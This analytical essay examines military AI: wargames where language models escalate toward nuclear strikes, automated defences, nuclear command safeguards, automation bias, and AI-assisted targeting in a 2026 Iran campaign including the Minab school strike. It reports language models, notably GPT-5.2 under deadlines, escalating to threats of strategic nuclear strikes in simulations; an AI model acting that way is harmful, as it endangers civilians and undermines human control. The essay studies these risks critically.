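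Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's play more than any other model's. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight that had one. Its median peak on Payne's escalation scale rose from 175, a little above the threshold for nuclear signalling, to 900, above the threshold for threatening a strategic strike. This is at most indirect support for Johnson's view of time pressure, because the deadlines limited the number of turns rather than the time the model had to think. The pressure came from the prospect that a losing position would soon become final. Payne also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

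The rules probably encouraged escalation as well. The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so players had little reason to concede. No people played the same games for comparison, but Payne cites earlier work by Max Lamparth and colleagues, who found that language models acted more aggressively than national security experts in a US–China crisis scenario.

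Nazir and Imtiaz overstate the findings when they write that the simulation "proved" that AI systems do not observe the nuclear taboo, the norm against using nuclear weapons. Payne tested three models in 21 games, and GPT-5.2 tried to confine its strikes to military targets. His results are more useful as a warning about testing. An armed force that tested an advisory system only in open-ended exercises might judge it cautious, then receive very different advice in a crisis with a deadline.

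### Defences that cannot wait

Some decisions leave no time for a person to approve them. *Untying the OODA Loop* (White, 2026) gives the examples of Aegis and Phalanx, which defend warships, and Israel's Iron Dome. Their software predicts where an incoming weapon will be and fires at it automatically. A warship could be lost if a person had to approve each shot.

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, extends this argument to cyber defence. According to an industry tracker it cites, the average time between a software flaw's disclosure and its first observed use in an attack fell from about a year in 2021 to less than a day in 2026. Requiring a person to approve every repair is therefore both a safeguard and a disadvantage. The article does not apply this to all military decisions, and it distinguishes reversible actions from irreversible ones. Unlike many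 faulty software repairs, a raid on Yulin cannot be undone.

This is a good objection to any rule that a person must approve every action, and Johnson's scenarios do not answer it, but they do show how hard it is to define defence. In the 2025 version of the invasion, the US ship's system destroys drones on a reconnaissance mission and classifies this as self-defence. Allowing a system to shoot down an incoming missile is fairly safe because a missile in flight is easy to tell from a peaceful act. Near Taiwan, much of what a ship detects would be more ambiguous.

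### Judgment before the crisis

White, the deputy director of the Army War College's Center for Strategic Leadership, thinks AI is replacing Boyd's loop with a straight line from prediction to action. In such a system, software acts once its confidence in a prediction crosses a preset threshold, and the only human decision is where to set it. White shares Johnson's fear of a flash war and compares it to the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms helped wipe out roughly a trillion dollars of stock market value in minutes.

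White wants commanders to require near-certainty in an ambiguous crisis and accept less certainty in fast defensive fighting. White also wants systems to default to a defensive or non-violent response when their confidence is low. In the 2027 story, this default would have kept drones that had lost contact from firing. White recommends that commanders have teams try to deceive their own software, and have staff reconstruct by hand, at random intervals, the reasoning behind the software's plans.

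Thresholds are less dependable than defaults. If a system assesses 1,000 ambiguous contacts with 99% confidence in each, it will misjudge about ten of them even if that figure is accurate. In a war unlike any in its training data, the figure may be wrong too. One reader commented below White's article that a confidence score is "calcified history", the product of data and institutional choices that predate the crisis. White's proposal still fits Johnson's claim that human judgment becomes more important, but people exercise much of that judgment months before the fighting, when they know least about the situation.

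### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan, a US lieutenant general, welcomes the statement but notes that it is not binding. It also leaves out the intelligence, early-warning and planning systems that shape what leaders believe before they decide. Both governments in Johnson's 2022 flash war scenario would have complied with the statement, since their leaders authorised the nuclear exchange themselves.

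Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. Nazir and Imtiaz favour "default-to-delay", a technical measure that would slow down a nuclear command system after an anomalous reading. This would build Petrov's caution into the system, but a government that fears losing its weapons to a first strike may be unwilling to wait.

In his 2023 essay, Johnson proposes four safeguards: thorough testing and security, limits on what AI may decide, clear protocols for different situations, and continued research on fail-safes. Limits on AI's authority would address the drones' attack on the carrier, but not the raid on Yulin or the nuclear explosion, which leaders ordered. His earlier recommendation, in the 2022 flash war article, would help more at that point. He urged states to separate nuclear weapons and their command systems from conventional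 forces, so that an attack on one would not look like an attack on the other.

### Which human?

Most of these proposals depend on a person using the available time well. In his 2026 article on generative AI, Johnson describes how forecasts could make this harder. Software that simulates an enemy's plans may make unlikely escalation seem normal and a guess about intentions seem certain. It may also lead each side to act on its forecast in ways that confirm the other side's.

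Johnson illustrates this with another Taiwan crisis, set in 2028. A US system estimates an 82% chance of Chinese missile strikes on Guam or Okinawa, and US forces disperse. China's system then reports a 91% chance of an American strike, and China mobilises its missile brigades, which raises the US estimate to 95%. Johnson wrote the article's scenarios with the help of language models, including ChatGPT, partly to show how such software depicts a crisis. Some of the escalation may therefore reflect the models' tendencies.

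Johnson (2026), in *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making*, considers the leaders who receive such forecasts. He borrows psychologist Philip Tetlock's distinction between "foxes", who think flexibly and in probabilities, and "hedgehogs", who hold to one doctrine. Johnson expects the two types to differ in when they trust, question or override the same advice. If told there is an 82% chance of attack, a fox might ask what else could explain the evidence. A hedgehog who already expected war might give the order, while one convinced that China was bluffing might dismiss a correct warning.

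## AI targeting in the 2026 Iran war and the chain of command

Johnson expects AI to strain the chain of command by requiring junior leaders to make technical and political judgments quickly and by giving senior officers enough data to make those leaders' decisions for them. In 2026 the United States made AI central to its targeting in a large air campaign against Iran, and the reporting on that campaign is relevant to some of these claims.

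### Corporals and generals

General Charles Krulak of the US Marine Corps (Johnson places him in the Army) coined the term "strategic corporal" in the late 1990s for a small-unit leader whose decisions can affect a whole war. Krulak thought recruitment, training and mentoring could prepare such leaders. Johnson doubts this will be enough, because a squad leader using AI would also have to judge whether a prediction was reliable, whether acting on it was ethical, and whether changed circumstances meant the system needed adjusting. Under pressure, that leader might ignore the software or alter it without permission, and end up working against the government's aims.

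A "tactical general" is a senior officer who watches a distant fight on a screen and starts to direct it. Johnson accepts that this can help, since nobody understands a commander's intent better than the commander. But mission command also depends on information from the field. Junior officers who only carry out instructions may stop reporting what they see or follow an order they should have questioned. Their lack of practice in making decisions will matter most if the enemy jams communications.

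Johnson says that how the two tendencies will interact is an open question. That makes his prediction hard to test, because an army that pushed decisions down and one that pulled them up could both seem to confirm it. He is more definite near the end of the article, where he warns that in the extreme case tactical generals will rise and strategic corporals will wither.

### Perrow against Boyd

To prevent this, Johnson turns to Boyd, who wanted subordinates to have the initiative and seniors to resist interfering. But Johnson also relies on Perrow. In Johnson's summary, complex systems need decentralised control, while tightly coupled systems need centralised control so that the organisation can respond before a failure spreads. Johnson describes military AI as both complex and tightly coupled. He reports that Perrow rejected decentralisation for such systems because people lower down cannot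 foresee failures that may arise anywhere in the system. Ten pages later, Johnson cites the same pages of Perrow's book to support the claim that centralisation makes accidents more likely.

Perrow concluded in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that no structure can meet both demands at once, and that some systems of this kind are too dangerous to keep. This supports Johnson's expectation of accidents, but not his preference for Boyd's remedy.

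The argument can be repaired if mission command loosens the coupling between units and headquarters. A mistake at headquarters does less damage when units can carry on without it. An army would also have to preserve some slack, such as time for a second look at a target or the ability to fight with the software switched off. Johnson does not make this case, and the drive for a faster loop makes slack harder to keep because it looks like delay.

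### Automation bias and the Patriot

Automation bias can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Johnson bases his claim that people under stress defer to machines on "recent studies", but the work he cites dates from 2004, long before officers could ask a language model for a plan. The War College wargame, in which a player defended a faulty plan because the machine had approved it, is newer but only an anecdote.

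Johnson's example from combat is a Patriot air-defence battery that shot down a US Navy F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing its pilot. He says the automated system misidentified the jet and the operators failed to correct the error.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in that war. It reported in 2005 that the system had operated largely automatically and that training had taught crews to trust its software. Automatic operation makes sense against a barrage of missiles, but Iraq fired few, and many friendly aircraft were flying.

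The crews therefore deferred to the software partly because the Army had trained them to. This makes the shootdown a weaker example of mental bias than Johnson suggests, but a good example of how an organisation can make trust in a machine routine. It also gives some reason for hope, because an army can also train crews to question software.

### A thousand targets in a day

The US air campaign, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026 alongside Israeli attacks. Central Command, the headquarters for US forces in the Middle East, relied on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and intelligence platform. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven helped to identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them. Staff can plan a strike in Maven by clicking, dragging and dropping, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes, according to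 Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Anthropic's language model Claude was one component of Maven (Defense One, 2026).

Accounts differ on what Claude did. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used it through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps intelligence officers find points of interest. The two accounts may be closer than they seem, since a point of interest can become a target once an officer accepts it.

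The opening pace was more than double that of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Kane and Chaudhry, and the campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but this doesn't measure how long officers spent on each target, because many people work in parallel and some targets may have been on file for years.

The best evidence about how targets were checked is second-hand. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article, summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The officials said that building and vetting target lists used to take staff hours and now took minutes. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, who told O'Connor that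 the time for review was "exceedingly small". Neither article gives the review time for a single target.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said on 11 March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He also said that AI could cut processes that had taken hours or days to seconds. These remarks do not specify which officers approved the targets or how much they could check. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

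### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and an adjacent pharmacy in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Egypt Independent reported that Iranian state media put the toll at 182.

The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Most of what outsiders know about the cause therefore comes from unnamed officials, satellite images and video.

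These sources largely agree that the intelligence was out of date. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and US databases still listed the site as military. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. Bloomberg reported that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not linked to the main intelligence database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that also describes a missed note and unconnected systems.

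The Pentagon had also cut the staff who might have caught the mistake. ProPublica reported that Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one, though the command refilled a few posts for the Iran campaign. According to Bloomberg's sources, nobody responsible for preventing civilian harm reviewed the site before the strike.

The role of AI is harder to establish. Bloomberg's sources listed overreliance on AI among the causes and said that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Maven did not flag the problem at Minab. If the sources are right, this was the second kind of automation bias, in which people take the absence of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong.

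CNN's sources described nearly the opposite. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), they said the targeting platform contained alerts to recheck old intelligence, which officials repeatedly ignored for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if the alerts concerned the age of the file while staff expected Maven to detect that the building had become a school.

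| Reported failure | Part played by AI |
|---|---|
| Databases still listed the school as a military site | None known |
| An analyst's correction did not reach the main database | None known |
| The Pentagon cut civilian-harm staff | None |
| Staff had minutes for work that once took hours | Made the pace possible, though leaders ordered the large assault |
| Staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence | Direct, if Bloomberg's sources are right |
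| Officials ignored alerts to recheck old intelligence | The platform supplied the warnings |

Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they thought was a common human one. Semafor's sources also blamed people, and said that a reviewer with only the old information would have had little reason to doubt the target. Retired General David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He may well be right, but automation bias could still have influenced that person's decision.

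Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. It has since added a function to Maven that checks the intelligence behind a target again for inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

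Using more AI to correct a possible overreliance on AI can make sense, because comparing an old record with a new satellite image is a well-defined task with plenty of data, the kind that Goldfarb and Lindsay would give to machines. The danger is that staff will treat the new check as they reportedly treated Maven, and assume that a target without a warning is safe to strike.

### Which of Johnson's claims the war tests

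The campaign is relevant to Johnson's warning that tactical speed can distract leaders from strategy. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted. In late November, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region, and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively blockaded. Feldstein told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". But the United States also fought long, indecisive wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan, where it had no such software, so AI may have contributed to the mistake in Iran without being necessary for it.

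Minab also shows how a single targeting error can become a political problem for a government. A UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and O'Connor reports that controversy over US use of AI has fuelled Iran's claims that the war is illegal. This gives some support to Johnson's view that tactical decisions have strategic effects, but it doesn't show that the strike changed the course of the war or that AI made the difference. The overwhelmed crew of the USS *Vincennes* had no modern AI when they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people.

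Faster targeting can lead to more mistakes even when each decision is no worse. If one target in 1,000 is wrong, 1,000 strikes will produce about one error and 13,000 will produce about 13. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that merely copies existing procedures can speed up this kind of error. Lewis thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine made the decision.

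Perrow's idea of tight coupling only partly fits the war. The pace left little time to catch a bad target before it was struck. But the analyst's correction did not reach the planners because two databases were not connected. Closer links between systems might have saved the school, although they can also spread a false record to more people.

The idea of the strategic corporal remains untested, because most of the reporting concerns staff who selected targets for a missile and air campaign rather than platoon leaders cut off from their headquarters. There is also no good evidence of tactical generals. ProPublica reported that the level of authorisation required for lethal force had been lowered, which suggests delegation more than micromanagement, but this was a policy change rather than an effect of software.

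Pentagon policy may nevertheless make it harder for officers at any level to judge AI as Johnson wants. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt leading models within 30 days of release. Kane and Chaudhry argue that this leaves too little time to learn how a model fails. They also worry that fluent recommendations with precise coordinates invite too much trust. An officer who spent months learning when to doubt one model may have to start again with the next.

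### One model, many commanders

Johnson's two figures are at opposite ends of the hierarchy. Captain Theo Lipsky, who teaches at West Point, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute that AI could also centralise decisions without moving them up to a general. If every lieutenant consults the same model, each may appear to decide independently while all receive the same advice. Lipsky calls this centralisation "within an imperfect model". The Army wants mission command partly for the ingenuity of subordinates, and a shared model could reduce the variety of their ideas.

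Lipsky draws on Leo Tolstoy, who served as an artillery officer in the Crimean War and later wrote about generals who saw patterns in battles where there were none. A language model may also produce false patterns when it fills the gaps in incomplete reports. A sergeant on the ground might see that the model's prediction is wrong, but a lieutenant who regards the model as more than human may still believe it.

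This answers a difficulty in Johnson's account, because an army could delegate every decision on paper and still lose the independence that mission command requires. It also makes Perrow's idea of tight coupling more concrete, since one fault in a shared model could mislead many units at once. Using several models would reduce the problem, and in May the Pentagon raised the number of companies whose leading models it allows on its most secret networks from one to eight. But using different models can't correct a shared database that describes a school as a military site.

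Lipsky would confine AI largely to frequent, structured tasks such as forecasting fuel needs. Officers would first learn to plan without it, and would have to requalify in this throughout their careers. Lipsky also wants field exercises that give leaders a model that hallucinates, much as George Marshall once gave infantry students bad maps, and grade them on whether they notice. The Army could then measure whether its officers can catch a machine's mistakes, which it could not do by generally telling them to stay sceptical.

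### Command by stated intent

In *Humanity's Last Order*, Lacey (2026) thinks such safeguards will not last. Lacey expects AI to control military operations entirely after 2030, at least in the decisive early engagements, and predicts that any country that insists on keeping people in or on the loop will lose. People would command mainly by stating their intent beforehand, which extends mission command from human subordinates to machines.

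The prediction depends on artificial general intelligence, which Lacey expects by 2035 even on a cautious reading of industry forecasts. Lacey and Johnson agree that officers will need a deeper understanding of war, but Lacey thinks they will need it to prepare the instructions, since nobody will have time to intervene once the fighting starts.

The opening of the Iran war casts doubt on the idea that a rapid first strike will decide a war. Lacey could reply that Iran had no comparable system, so the war is weak evidence about a contest between two forces that both operate at machine speed. Against an opponent that fast, waiting for human approval might be fatal.

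However, stating intent does not correct errors in a machine's records. Even a machine that faithfully follows a commander's orders to destroy a naval base and spare civilians will attack the school next door if its records list the school as part of the base.
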